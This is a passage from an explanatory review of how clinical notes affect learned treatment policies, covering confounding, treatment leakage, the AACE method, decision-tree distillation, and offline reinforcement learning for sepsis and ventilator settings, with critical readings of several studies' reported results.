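| Still bleeding | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Not bleeding | 20 | 3 (15%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All patients | 100 | 27 (27%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

A model that has only the fields can learn only the bottom row, so the tabular policy recommends against surgery for everyone. This policy seems to lower mortality from 22.5% (45 of 200) to 18%. But if bleeding is the only confounder, 50% of the bleeding patients and 10% of the others would die without surgery, or 30% overall.

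Operating on everyone would lower mortality to 22.5%, so surgery is better on average, although the fields suggest the opposite. The best policy is to operate only on the bleeding patients, which would lower mortality to 20%.

The doubly robust formula does not fix this, because neither of its models has the bleeding information. More data would not help either. With 200,000 such patients, the fields would still give 27% and 18%.

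Here, using the notes to estimate the effect of surgery changes the blanket recommendation from "never operate" to "always operate", which saves 7.5 lives per 100 patients. Using them again to decide who gets surgery saves another 2.5. Only the second use requires the policy to take notes as input.

The wrong policy is also the easiest to copy. A decision tree with no splits copies it with 100% fidelity, while a tree that copies the best policy needs a split on bleeding. A tree without access to the notes would match the best policy on only half the patients.

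How often this happens in real hospitals is hard to measure because nobody knows the true treatment effects. In *Uncovering interpretable potential confounders in electronic medical records*, Zeng, Gensheimer and colleagues (2022) searched the clinical text of cancer patients for possible confounders, then compared the treatment effects estimated with and without them to the results of randomised trials. Trials are a useful check because they assign treatment by chance, so bleeding or anything else in the notes cannot influence who gets which treatment.

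### An embedding can lose the confounder

Adding notes removes the bias only if the confounder is in the text and is preserved when the text is converted to numbers. The review *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) calls the first condition the major assumption of the field. A doctor may not write down a symptom, the language model may cut off the end of a long record, and principal component analysis may discard a rare finding.

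Arno, Rabaey and Demeester (2024), in *From Text to Treatment Effects*, measured the error in estimated treatment effects on simulated patient records from SimSUM, then called SynSum. In these records, five symptoms influence both whether a patient is prescribed antibiotics and how many days the patient stays home, and only the note mentions them. With 3,000 training records, the error was lower with embeddings of the notes than with background fields alone, but higher than with the true symptoms. Embeddings from a medical language model did no better than those from a general one.

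In the simulation, even the true symptoms hardly helped three of the four estimation methods when there were 300 training records. The liver study had a similar number, with about 361 patients in its training half. Real data may be more or less noisy than the simulation, but this result is a reason to doubt that better control of confounding explains the large gains that Bertsimas and colleagues report for notes.

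The choice of outcome model matters too. *Reading Between the Lines* (Dawoud and El-Shamy, 2026) simulates 2,000 freelancers, some of whom take a training course that raises monthly earnings by $557 on average. More able freelancers are more likely to take the course, and their profile texts reflect their ability. Dawoud and El-Shamy compressed the text embeddings to 30 numbers with principal component analysis, much as Bertsimas and colleagues compress theirs to 32.

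The estimated effect was $866 with fields alone, $690 with embeddings and boosted trees, and $615 with embeddings and a neural network. On average over ten repetitions, two kinds of boosted trees overestimated the effect by 23% and 17%, and the neural network by 8%. This fits the earlier point about slanted boundaries, since trees work poorly when information is spread over many components, including when they are used to estimate outcomes.

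Dawoud and El-Shamy report that an optimised network's estimate came within 1% of the true value. That may be partly luck, because some bias should remain however good the network is. Their simulated profiles depend on ability, but motivation also affects who takes the course and what they earn.

### AACE: using expert annotations only in training

In *Personalized Treatment Effect Estimation from Unstructured Data*, Arno and Demeester (2025) propose measuring the confounders separately. In the 2026 revision, which calls the method AACE, experts read the training notes and record the relevant confounders as ordinary fields, but new patients need no annotation.

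AACE first uses the annotated confounders x to estimate propensities and outcomes, and computes a doubly robust score for each patient. In the notation of the reward matrix, the score for surgery is

Δ(i) = Γ(i, surgery) − Γ(i, no surgery)

It then trains a second model to predict this score from r, the patient's tabular fields and note embedding. For each new patient, the second model estimates the effect from r alone, and the hospital treats the patients with the largest estimated benefit, up to its budget.

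What the second model learns is called the coarsened effect:

D(r) = sum over all x of D(x) · P(x | r)

Here D(x) is the true effect for patients with confounders x, and P(x | r) is the probability of those confounders given the fields and the embedding. In the liver example, surgery lowers the risk of death by 20 points for bleeding patients and raises it by 5 points for the others. If the embedding indicates a 90% chance of bleeding, the coarsened effect is 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 5 = −17.5 points. Surgery is the better choice whenever the chance of bleeding is above 20%.

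If the embedding retains no information about the bleeding, the chance is 50% for everyone and the coarsened effect is −7.5 points. That is the correct average, whereas the estimate from the fields alone was +9, which has the wrong sign. But the policy can no longer distinguish between the patients.

Arno and Demeester also prove a condition under which coarsening does not change who gets treated. Rank the patients by true benefit. With a budget of k patients, let g be the difference in benefit between patient k and patient k + 1, and let δ be the largest difference between any patient's true and coarsened effect. The same k patients are selected if

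2δ < g

Coarsening can lower the estimated benefit of a patient inside the budget by at most δ and raise that of a patient outside it by at most δ. So if the two estimates started more than 2δ apart, their order can't reverse.

This condition will rarely hold in practice. If the benefits of 1,000 patients are spread evenly over 40 percentage points, patients next to each other in the ranking differ by 0.04 points, so δ would have to be below 0.02 points. The proof also assumes that no two patients have the same effect, but in SynSum the effect depends on symptoms that can combine in only 48 ways. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the ranking can still be good when the condition fails, though only experiments can determine how good it is.

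### What the AACE experiments found

SynSum contains 10,000 simulated visits to a doctor for respiratory complaints, with notes written by GPT-4. Arno and Demeester gave it new treatments and outcomes for the 2026 version. Lower outcomes are better, and antibiotics change the outcome by −3.8 for a patient with high fever, cough and shortness of breath, but by +1.1 for one with only pain and a blocked nose. The true symptoms stand in for expert annotations.

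They used four metrics:

- AUTOC measures the ranking. For each possible budget, take the average effect among the selected patients and subtract the average effect among all patients. AUTOC averages these differences over all budgets. A random ranking scores about 0, and here lower is better.
- The mean policy value is the average outcome when the top-ranked patients get treatment, averaged over all budgets.
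- The 10% value is the average outcome when the budget covers 10% of patients.
- PEHE is the typical error in the estimated effects: the square root of the average squared difference from the true effect.

With 4,000 training records, the results were:

| Method | AUTOC | Mean value | 10% value | PEHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by predicted risk | −0.22 | 0.77 | 1.18 | – |
| Fields and embeddings | −0.51 | 0.66 | 1.12 | 0.59 |
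| AACE | −0.56 | 0.65 | 1.11 | 0.53 |
| Same learner, embeddings blanked out | −0.28 | 0.76 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| AACE, embeddings blanked out | −0.32 | 0.74 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| Rank by true effect | −0.74 | 0.61 | 1.08 | 0 |

Ranking by risk does badly because the sickest patients are not always the ones who benefit most. Most of the improvement in the ranking comes from the notes. Blanking out the embeddings presumably leaves only the background fields. Restoring the embeddings without annotations improves AUTOC by 0.23, and adding the annotations improves it by another 0.05. In a separate comparison, Arno and Demeester kept the scores Δ the same and changed only the second model's inputs. The error was much lower with the notes than with the fields alone.

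However, AUTOC doesn't measure everything the annotations do. It subtracts the average effect, so an error that is the same for every patient doesn't change it. Such an error doesn't affect which patients should get a hospital's 100 doses, but it can reverse the recommendation for everyone when the choice is between surgery and no surgery, as in the liver data.

PEHE includes this kind of error, but part of PEHE is unavoidable because the inputs don't fully reveal the symptoms. If AACE's PEHE is close to that unavoidable minimum, the avoidable part for the fields-only learner is about √(0.93² − 0.75²) = 0.55, compared with an average effect of about −1. With the embeddings, it is about √(0.59² − 0.53²) = 0.26. By this rough calculation, which counts random noise as well as bias, the notes remove about half of the avoidable error even without annotations.

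AACE's advantage depends on good annotations. When Arno and Demeester removed one of the five annotated confounders, AUTOC rose to −0.51, which cancelled the gain over using embeddings without any annotation. Replacing a quarter of the annotations with random values raised it to −0.49. They describe the method as robust to moderately imperfect annotations, which is true only in the sense that its performance declines gradually. Adding irrelevant annotations did almost no harm, so experts should probably record too much instead of too little.

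A better language model helped about as much as the annotations. With embeddings from Gemma, a newer model, the learner without annotations scored −0.57, and AACE scored −0.60.

In the 2025 version of the study, learning directly from the embeddings did well in every experiment, and methods that used measured confounders did better only when many of those measurements were available. The later SynSum experiments led to a different conclusion, but they have stronger confounding by design, so the two results are compatible. The benefit of annotation depends on the strength of the confounding, which is unknown in real records.

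Simulated notes are also unusually informative. A classifier could detect each symptom from the SynSum embeddings with an AUC of at least 0.93. MIMIC-Syn is a harder test that combines real intensive-care notes with simulated treatments and outcomes. Its confounders are four heart and blood-pressure diagnoses, which a classifier could detect with AUCs between 0.69 and 0.92.

AACE had the lowest error in estimated treatment effects (PEHE) on MIMIC-Syn, 0.45 compared with 0.57 to 0.60 for the methods without annotations. Its AUTOC, which measures how well a method ranks patients by treatment benefit, was −0.17. That was hardly better than the −0.16 of two of the methods without annotations, and far from the −0.43 of a perfect ranking. The annotations improved the estimated effects much more than they improved the choice of which patients to treat.

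### Different methods pick different real patients

The third dataset, MIMIC-Real, has 8,685 intensive-care stays with real treatments and outcomes. The policy uses age, sex and the notes from the first three hours to determine who should get antibiotics. Of the patients who received antibiotics in the next six hours, 16.4% died in hospital, compared with 11.0% of the others. Doctors give antibiotics to patients with suspected severe infections, so the raw death rates can make antibiotics look harmful.

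Arno and Demeester used vital signs such as temperature and blood pressure in place of annotations. Their test is somewhat artificial, because a hospital would normally give a policy these measurements directly. It still shows that the embeddings retain little information, because a classifier could detect abnormal vital signs from them with AUCs of only 0.63 to 0.71.

They then compared which 10% of patients each method would treat first. The Jaccard similarity was 0.155 between AACE and TARNet, a neural network that estimates effects directly from the embeddings, and 0.076 between AACE and ranking by risk. If the test set had 868 patients, each list would have 87 names. AACE's list would have about 23 patients in common with TARNet's and about 12 with the risk ranking's, while two random lists would have about nine in common.

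Nobody can tell from these data which list is best. The low overlap is partly noise, since TARNet's figure varied by 0.115 between runs. Still, which patients get priority depends on the estimation method, just as the estimated gains in the valve data depended on the reward matrix. A tree fitted to any one of these policies would explain that policy's list but would not show that another reasonable method picks mostly different people.

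### Notes that reveal the treatment

None of the simulated experiments tests what happens when a note reveals the treatment. Real doctors often write down what they plan to do, but the notes in SynSum and MIMIC-Syn don't reveal the simulated treatment because their writers didn't know about it.

*Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference* (Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson, 2022) formally defines text as leaking the treatment if it helps to predict the treatment even after accounting for the confounders. For example, "scheduled for surgery" is leakage because it only reports the decision to operate, while "still bleeding" is not, even though it also predicts surgery, because it is a reason for the operation.

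Leakage can make an estimate that uses the text worse than one that ignores it. In a simulation with a true effect of 5, Daoud and colleagues got −2.3 when they ignored the confounder and −7.0 when they adjusted for leaky text. After they removed exactly the paragraphs that the treatment had influenced, the estimate was 3.5, with a 95% interval that included 5.

One reason notes can change the estimate is a loss of overlap. Estimating a treatment's effect requires data on similar patients who received different treatments. If the notes mention a planned operation for every surgical patient and for no one else, the surgical patients have no comparable patients who went without surgery. In the simulation, the estimated propensities (each patient's probability of receiving the treatment) clustered near 0 and 1, which indicates little overlap.

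The doubly robust formula then no longer corrects for a wrong outcome model, as happened with the minimum propensity of one in the valve study. The prediction for the treatment a patient did not receive is also less reliable, because a model trained on patients without surgery had no notes mentioning a planned operation in its training data. The simulation used only reweighting, so a doubly robust estimate with good outcome models might be less affected.

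Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, prove a limit on how much overlap can remain. They study texts whose wording is itself the treatment, but the limit applies to any representation of a text. If R is the lowest possible error rate when predicting the treatment from the representation, then

share of patients with a propensity between α and 1 − α ≤ R / α

If a classifier can predict surgery from the notes with a 2% error rate, at most 0.02/0.10 = 20% of patients have a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9. Even the best guess for a patient in that range has at least a 10% chance of being wrong, so if more than 20% of patients were in it, the overall error rate would exceed 2%.

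Very accurate prediction of the treatment is therefore a warning sign, though doctors may also have good reasons to choose predictably. In the liver example, knowing who is bleeding is enough to guess the treatment correctly for 80% of patients. If the notes raise that to 99%, they must contain information besides who is bleeding.

### Removing leakage without removing the confounder

Deleting everything from the notes that predicts the treatment would not fix this, because it would also delete "still bleeding" and return the estimates to 27% and 18%. When Daoud and colleagues removed too much text in their 2022 simulation, the estimate was −2.9, about as bad as ignoring the confounder.

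*Detecting and Mitigating Treatment Leakage in Text-Based Causal Inference* (Daoud, Johansson and Jerzak, 2026) compares four automatic ways to remove leakage. One deletes passages that resemble known descriptions of the treatment, and another deletes passages that a classifier flags. The other two remove treatment-related topics or directions from the text's numerical representation. Moderate settings generally had less bias than strict or lenient ones, and removing directions worked much worse than the other three methods. If this holds for clinical embeddings, it is better to delete treatment-revealing sentences before computing the embedding than to repair the embedding afterwards.

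Checking the dates of notes catches only some leakage. Daoud and colleagues give the example of a doctor who writes on 1 January that a patient will get a treatment and gives it on 2 January. The note predates the treatment but reveals it as clearly as a note written afterwards.

When nobody knows how much a text leaks, one group of researchers recommends repeating the analysis with different amounts of text removed and reporting the range of estimates. They did this for the effect of International Monetary Fund employment policies on child vaccination, using 291 versions of the programme documents. Adding text to the tabular data raised the estimated effects from about 5–7 percentage points to about 7–10, and the estimates stayed between about 5 and 13 across all versions. This is reassuring, but the researchers note that estimates can also stay stable because the leakage is too entangled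 with the rest of the text to remove.

Another approach, proposed in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, is to train the representation to keep information about confounders and drop whatever predicts only the treatment. Principal component analysis does not separate the two. In the liver example, the trained representation would keep "still bleeding" and drop "scheduled for surgery".

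In *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation*, Feng, Deng and colleagues (2026) penalise a network whenever its internal representation predicts the treatment. They tested this on marketing data by adding an artificial column that revealed the treatment. The column's correlation with the outcome was 0.74 in training but about 0.06 in the later test period. On a scale where a random ranking scores about 0, the network scored −0.07 without the penalty and 0.11 with it.

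The method is designed for randomised experiments, where no genuine confounder predicts the treatment. In hospital records, where confounders do predict it, the same penalty could remove information about a confounder such as bleeding along with the leaked treatment information.

### Why leakage can make a policy look easy to copy

Suppose the reports of all surgical patients contain the phrase "scheduled for surgery", and one note component captures it. The reward matrix then contains poor predictions of how these patients would do without surgery. If the predictions are too optimistic, the network learns to recommend against surgery whenever the phrase appears. A tree with one split on that component reproduces the network's recommendations almost perfectly.

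Held-out fidelity would be high, because the test patients' reports contain the same phrase. The estimated outcomes could also look good, since the test-set reward matrix can have the same fault. The problem appears only when the hospital uses the policy before a decision, because no report contains the phrase yet and every patient goes down the same branch.

If notes make a policy more complex but also leak the treatment, fidelity may stay the same or rise, so leakage could hide the effect that Bertsimas and colleagues observed. The small drops they measured do not rule this out.

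### What a faithful tree of a biased policy is worth

In the liver example, the tree with no branches copies the tabular policy perfectly, but 30% of patients die if doctors follow it, compared with 20% under the best policy. Leaving out the note leads to ten more deaths per 100 patients, and fidelity doesn't reflect them because it only measures how closely the tree matches the tabular policy.

An imperfect copy of the best policy does much less harm. Suppose a tree disagrees with that policy on 3.6% of patients, the size of the drop in fidelity in the liver data. Even if every disagreement withholds surgery from a bleeding patient, raising that patient's risk of death by 20 points, this adds about 0.7 deaths per 100 patients (3.6% × 20 points). Real confounding may be far weaker than in this example, but losing a few points of fidelity is a poor reason to leave out notes that contain an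 important confounder.

A middle option for a hospital that wants a readable policy is to use the notes to estimate the effects but base the policy only on the fields. Under that policy in the example, everyone gets the operation and 22.5% die. It is as simple as the biased policy and saves 7.5 of the ten lives. Similarly, in the SynSum results with the embeddings blanked out, using the annotations to estimate effects reduced the error from 0.93 to 0.75. The approach still requires notes that contain the confounder and don't leak the treatment.

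A tree that faithfully represents a biased policy can still be useful if it leads someone to notice the bias. A surgeon who reads "no surgery for any of these patients" may well ask about the ones who are still bleeding. But the surgeon has to think of the missing factor, and the tree has to be readable enough to show that it is missing. If the tree splits on component 14, the surgeon can't tell whether the policy already accounts for bleeding.

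## Policies that decide again and again during a hospital stay

A surgeon chooses a heart valve once, but doctors in intensive care adjust fluids, blood-pressure drugs or a ventilator every few hours. Each choice affects the condition they have to treat next. Researchers usually divide the stay into four-hour steps, so 72 hours of care involves 18 decisions.

The input to the policy is then a history of measurements, treatments and notes. The reward often comes only at the end, for example +1 if the patient survives and −1 if not. To learn from such records, researchers estimate Q(s,a), the total future reward expected if a patient in condition s gets treatment a now and the policy makes every later choice. This is called reinforcement learning. It is "offline" when the software learns only from old records, without trying treatments on patients.

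### Small copying errors add up

Suppose a decision tree matches the policy network on 95% of individual decisions. If the mismatches are independent, the tree matches the network on every decision in only about 40% of stays with 18 decisions (0.95^18).

The disagreements are unlikely to be independent. If the tree gives a patient far more fluid than the network would have, the patient may four hours later be in a condition that is rare in the records, because doctors rarely gave that much. The tree was fitted to few such patients, so it is more likely to disagree with the network again. In the worst case, it disagrees at every step after the first disagreement, and the average number of disagreements per stay rises from 0.9 to 6.5.

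VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, deals with this by letting the tree act. It records the situations the tree reaches, labels each with the action the network would have taken, adds these examples to the training data and fits a new tree. It also gives more weight to situations where a wrong choice would do more harm, measured by the gap between the best and worst Q values. In the video game Pong, this produced a tree with a perfect score.

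A hospital can't treat patients with a partly trained decision tree to see where its mistakes lead. It would need a simulator that predicts how patients respond. For a multimodal policy, the simulator would also have to predict the next note, or at least its note components, which is much harder than predicting a blood pressure.

The local tree surrogates of Mern and colleagues also need a simulator. The method starts from one situation, runs the policy forward many times and summarises its likely next choices as a tree. Such a tree could show a doctor what the policy will probably do for one patient over the next day, but it is little guide to what the policy would do for other patients. Mern and colleagues tested the method only on simulated tasks, including one about distributing vaccines.

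POETREE (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) fits trees directly to doctors' recorded decisions, so it needs no simulation. A learned summary of the patient's history adjusts the tree over time, so the tree for hour 20 can differ from the one for hour 4. On real and simulated medical data, POETREE reproduced doctors' decisions more accurately than earlier methods. But the history summary is a list of unnamed numbers, like the note components, so a doctor may be able to read each tree without knowing why it changed.

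*Black Box to Bedside*, by Lan, Yu and Charles, distils Q-networks for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, into shallow decision trees. The networks were trained on clinical time series. None of these methods was designed for clinical notes.

### Sepsis policies that read notes

Several groups have added clinical notes to the inputs of sepsis policies without trying to approximate the policies with decision trees. These policies usually choose a treatment every four hours from 25 combinations, made up of five dose levels of intravenous fluid and five of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

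*SAFER* (Shen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) predicts the next combination from up to eight earlier steps. BioClinicalBERT, a language model trained on clinical text, turns the notes into embeddings. Cross-attention then lets the network weight parts of the notes according to the measurements, and vice versa. The network learns mainly to imitate doctors, but training gives less weight to patients who died, since their treatment may have been wrong.

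The team also trained a version without notes:

| Measure | MIMIC-III, no notes | MIMIC-III, notes | MIMIC-IV, no notes | MIMIC-IV, notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, averaged over treatments | 0.765 | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.876 |
| Doctor's choice in the top three | 75.2% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 87.1% |
| Estimated reduction in mortality | 29.5% | 38.9% | 38.8% | 45.6% |

The first two rows compare the predictions with what doctors prescribed, mainly for patients who survived. Notes clearly help here, which is unsurprising because doctors write down what they plan to do. The 75% without notes is less impressive than it looks because one class makes up 61% of the treatment labels.

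The mortality figures come from a separate network that predicts deaths under the recommended treatments. Shen and colleagues define the reduction as a difference between two mortality rates, but only 12% of their MIMIC-III patients died, so the reduction can't be 38.9 percentage points. If it is a relative reduction, adding notes would prevent about one more death per 100 patients in each dataset. This estimate assumes the fields and notes contain every confounder.

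SAFER also withholds its least certain recommendations, using a statistical procedure called conformal selection. The procedure limits the expected share of released recommendations that have a high uncertainty score. The score measures how much two parts of the model disagree, so the limit does not apply to the share of harmful treatments.

The timing of notes is a bigger worry. A note from 10:00 that reports "started norepinephrine" is legitimate history for a decision at noon, but using it for a decision at 8:00 is treatment leakage. Shen and colleagues attached each note to the closest time step, which could be earlier than the note itself. If that happened often, some of the improvement in predicting prescriptions came from notes that already mentioned those prescriptions.

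*Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2026) handles this more carefully. At each step, its sepsis policy gets only the notes already written. It also gets the timing and frequency of the notes, because staff write more about patients who are getting worse.

The estimated value of the policy on MIMIC-III, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.574 without text to 0.679 with it. Without the notes from the eight hours before each decision, it was still 0.645. About two-thirds of the gain therefore does not depend on the newest notes, which makes leakage a less likely explanation, although a doctor may write down a plan more than eight hours ahead.

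The estimates are less reliable than their narrow confidence intervals suggest. Liang and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the total future reward under a policy. It estimated the value of the doctors' policy at 0.528. But 13.2% of the patients died, and with a discount of 1% per step over at most 18 steps, that mortality implies a value of at least about 0.59. If the test patients died at a similar rate, the method is off by 0.06 or more on the only policy whose results are known. The estimated gain from text is 0.105, so an error of that size matters. The error may partly cancel when two policies are compared, but nobody can check whether it does.

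### Policy values that are too high to be possible

The problem is worse in *MORE-CLEAR* (Lim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025). A language model summarises the notes, and a second model turns the summaries into embeddings. The policy keeps the patient's first note as permanent context and combines it with the latest note and the measurements. The reward is +1 if the patient survives for 90 days and −1 if not, and there are no other rewards, so no policy can have a value above 1.

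These estimates are for the structured policy and the version with ClinicalBERT embeddings, which the researchers consider the most robust. Both policies use the same learning algorithm.

| Dataset | Estimation method | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Doubly robust | 2.42 | 2.98 |
| | Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.62 | 1.35 |
| | Weighted importance sampling | 0.68 | 0.70 |
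| MIMIC-IV | Doubly robust | 3.79 | 3.68 |
| | Fitted Q-evaluation | 1.24 | 7.52 |
| | Weighted importance sampling | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Seoul hospital | Doubly robust | 2.49 | 2.74 |
| | Fitted Q-evaluation | 1.29 | 1.68 |
| | Weighted importance sampling | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Most of the doubly robust and fitted Q values are impossible, and Lim and colleagues do not comment on this. A value of 7.52, for example, would mean that more than 100% of patients survive. The large gains from notes under these two methods are therefore close to meaningless.

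Weighted importance sampling averages the outcomes of real patients, so its estimate can't exceed 1. It gives more weight to stays in which the doctors did what the policy would have done. Adding notes raises the estimate by 0.02 on MIMIC-III, equivalent to one percentage point of survival, and by 0.005 on MIMIC-IV. Both gains are smaller than the variation between training runs.

But this method is less reliable for long stays. If doctors make the policy's choice half the time, only one in 262,144 (2^18) stays with 18 decisions matches the policy on all of them. The datasets in these studies have tens of thousands of stays at most, so a few unusual patients can dominate the average.

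*ClinSDT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a third sepsis system that also feeds text embeddings to its policy. The text comes from fixed templates, not from doctors. The templates turn structured data into short descriptions of the patient's severity of illness, recent response to treatment and current risks, so the system provides no evidence about clinical notes.

On MIMIC-III, the estimated improvement in a severity score over ten steps was 8.75 points with the text and 1.53 without it, although everything in the text came from structured data. Wu and colleagues scored each version with its own prediction model, so part of the difference may come from the scoring. This is a warning for studies that use clinical notes, because a higher estimated value after adding text does not prove that the text contained new information.

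### When notes repeat earlier notes

Lim and colleagues also tried giving the policy all notes from a recent period. On MIMIC-III, the importance-sampling estimate fell from 0.67 with 12 hours of notes to 0.63 with 28 hours, possibly because older notes mostly repeat information the policy already has.

Doctors and nurses often start a note by copying the previous one, which is known as copy-forward. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (Weng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Vawdrey and colleagues of about 2.3 million inpatient notes, in which 42% of the notes were written using copy-paste and copied text made up 19% of the content. If 18 of a note's 20 sentences are copied from yesterday's note, its embedding will be almost the same as yesterday's, even if one of the new sentences is "now bleeding".

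Weng and colleagues compare each note with those from up to 18 earlier steps, using the kind of algorithm that programmers use to compare two versions of a file. It looks for the longest series of sentences that appears in both texts in the same order. Suppose the earlier note is

"Sedated. Lungs clear. No ventilator changes."

and the current one is

"Sedated. Lungs clear. Fever since noon. Cultures sent."

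The first two sentences of the current note count as old text and the last two as new. ClinicalBERT embeds each part separately, and principal component analysis compresses each embedding to 64 numbers.

This makes the input easier to inspect. A doctor can see exactly which sentences the policy received as new, and someone checking the policy can delete them and see whether the recommendation changes. If a tree splits on a component of the new text, its reader knows that the split concerns something recent, though the component itself is as hard to interpret as before.

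The comparison is literal, so "Lungs clear" and "Lungs are clear" count as different sentences. It also doesn't show whether a doctor confirmed a copied sentence or merely left it in, and it misses sentences that were removed. If yesterday's note contained "still bleeding" and today's does not, that is perhaps the most important change of the day, but it appears in neither the repeated nor the new text of today's note.

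Weng and colleagues also tested a version that separates old information from new after the embedding step. It finds the main directions in which the recent embeddings vary and treats as new only the part of the current embedding outside those directions. This version does not produce any sentences for a person to read.

### What removing repeated text achieved

The policies set the ventilator for 10,125 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III. They choose from seven levels for the size of each breath, four for the pressure that keeps the lungs open and seven for oxygen, which gives 196 combinations. The reward is based on blood oxygen, with penalties for very large breaths and high oxygen settings, and does not include survival.

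Weng and colleagues compare four inputs: fields only, fields with raw notes, and fields with each of the two separated versions. They report differences between the policy values and give no separate value for each input. These are the gains over fields only:

| Estimation method | Old and new sentences separated | Old and new separated after embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | +0.27 | +0.12 |
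| Weighted importance sampling | +0.64 | +0.40 |
| Weighted doubly robust | +0.41 | +0.22 |
| Simulation with a learned patient model | +0.75 | +0.73 |

All eight 95% intervals exclude zero. Separating sentences also beat raw notes by 0.28 to 0.69, depending on the method, and separating embeddings beat them by 0.14 to 0.46. Raw notes showed no clear gain over the fields alone. They did better only in the simulation, which is the least trustworthy because its patient model presumably has to predict the components of notes that were never written.

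The gains are modest. Each four-hour period on high oxygen carries a penalty of 0.75, so even the largest gain is equivalent to about one fewer of these periods per patient over three days.

Removing repetition may not be the only cause. The separated versions give the policy 128 numbers about the notes, while the raw version gives it 64. ClinicalBERT can process only 512 tokens at once, so splitting a long text in two may also let it process more of the text. Raw notes compressed to 128 numbers, or split in half at random, would have been useful controls.

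Weng and colleagues illustrate the benefit with one patient whose ventilation was stable. A new nursing note mentioned a planned operation, a possible transfusion and abnormal clotting. The doctor left the ventilator alone, and three of the four policies also kept its settings unchanged. The raw-note policy changed the setting, and the action codes suggest it increased each breath to about 8 to 9 mL per kilogram of ideal body weight, from about 7.

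They suggest that the raw-note policy reacted to information unrelated to ventilation. That is plausible, but the policies with separated text received the same information. Rerunning the raw-note policy without the sentence about the operation would have tested this explanation.

### Nobody measured whether notes make these policies harder to explain

None of the four studies that add real notes reports fitting a tree or any other transparent copy to its policy, and none compares how well anyone could explain the policy with and without notes. Liang and colleagues come closest by listing phrases that received high attention weights, such as "worsening hemodynamic instability", but they give no similar list for the policy without notes. The weights also show only which text the network drew on, not whether the treatment would change without it.

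Notes probably contain information relevant to repeated decisions. The main evidence is that they improve predictions of what doctors prescribe. How notes enter the policy probably matters too, since raw and separated text gave different results for the same patients. Neither finding shows whether a decision tree would match the policy's decisions less often if the policy used notes.

The drops of three to four points that Bertsimas and colleagues measured don't apply here either, because their trees chose once between two treatments, while these policies choose among as many as 196, up to 18 times per stay. But a drop of that size would matter more with repeated decisions. If agreement on each decision fell from 95% to 91.5%, and disagreements were independent, the share of 18-decision stays with full agreement would fall from 40% to 20%.

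The four ventilation policies would be well suited to measuring this because they share the same patients, rewards and learning algorithm. Fitting a tree of the same size to each policy would show whether raw notes lower the tree's agreement with the policy on new patients, and whether removing the repeated text restores it. This comparison would not need a simulator, but measuring how errors build up over a whole stay would require one.

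## Making the notes readable before the policy is learned

To avoid unreadable splits on note components, a hospital can instead turn each note into named variables before learning a policy. These variables, such as "severe calcification: yes" or "still bleeding: no", are added to the table as ordinary columns. A tree learned from that table can split on findings a doctor can look up in the report.

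Paschalidis and colleagues did a simple version of this for the valve choice, with code that copied measurements from imaging reports into columns. Such code works for numbers in a fixed format. Language models can also handle findings that each radiologist words differently. But almost all the evidence on named variables comes from predicting outcomes. No study appears to have compared a treatment policy learned from such variables with one learned from embeddings of the same notes.

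### From a note to a column

Someone first has to choose the questions. For the valves, a cardiologist might write "Does the CT report describe heavy calcification below the valve?", and a second doctor can check the answer against the report. In *CHiLL*, McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023) warn against questions such as "Is the patient at risk of death?" when the aim is to predict death, because the answer then needs as much explaining as the prediction. In a treatment policy, "Would surgery help this patient?" would have the same fault. "Is surgery planned?" would introduce treatment leakage, though anyone reading the list of questions could spot it.

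A language model then answers every question for every note. McInerney and colleagues used Flan-T5, a model that hospitals can run on their own computers, so no patient data has to leave the building. They recorded the answer as

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the model gives to each word. They also tested a version that records only 1 or 0.

Flan-T5 could take only short texts, so each note was cut into up to four pieces and the highest answer was kept. This makes false positives more likely in long records. If the model wrongly answers "yes" for 2% of pieces, and the errors are independent, a record with one piece has a 2% chance of a false "yes" and a record with ten pieces has an 18% chance. Sicker patients tend to have longer records, so the variable would partly measure record length. Newer models avoid this problem because they can take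 a whole record at once.

Missing information in a note can also be mistaken for a negative finding. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) told their model to answer "no" if the text did not contain enough information. Under that rule, a patient with no CT report gets the same value as one whose report rules out calcification. A third answer, "not mentioned", would distinguish the two cases.

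The answers also need checking by hand. A radiologist on McInerney and colleagues' team wrote 105 questions about chest X-ray reports and answered them for 50 reports. That is enough for common findings, but a finding present in 4% of reports would appear in only about two of the 50, too few to estimate how often the model misses it. Collecting 20 such cases would take about 500 reports.

The last step is to fit the policy. The named variables can go into the outcome models, the policy or both. Arno and Demeester's AACE needs expert annotations only for the training patients, but a tree that splits on named variables also needs their values for every new patient.

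### How much accuracy the named variables lose

McInerney and colleagues combined the answers in a weighted sum and compared it with ClinicalBERT, which they trained on the full text for each task. All four tasks are predictions. The table shows the AUC:

| Task | Yes/no answers | Probabilities | ClinicalBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.603 | 0.626 | 0.661 |
| Death in hospital | 0.719 | 0.806 | 0.874 |
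| Groups of diagnoses | 0.669 | 0.719 | 0.820 |
| Chest X-ray findings | 0.828 | 0.889 | 0.991 |

Named variables score 0.04 to 0.10 lower with probabilities and 0.06 to 0.16 lower with yes/no answers. The models are old, and the comparison puts named variables at a disadvantage. The first three tasks used only 12 questions, ten of them about the most common diagnosis codes. For the fourth, software derived the correct labels from the reports' own wording, which favours a model that uses the words directly.

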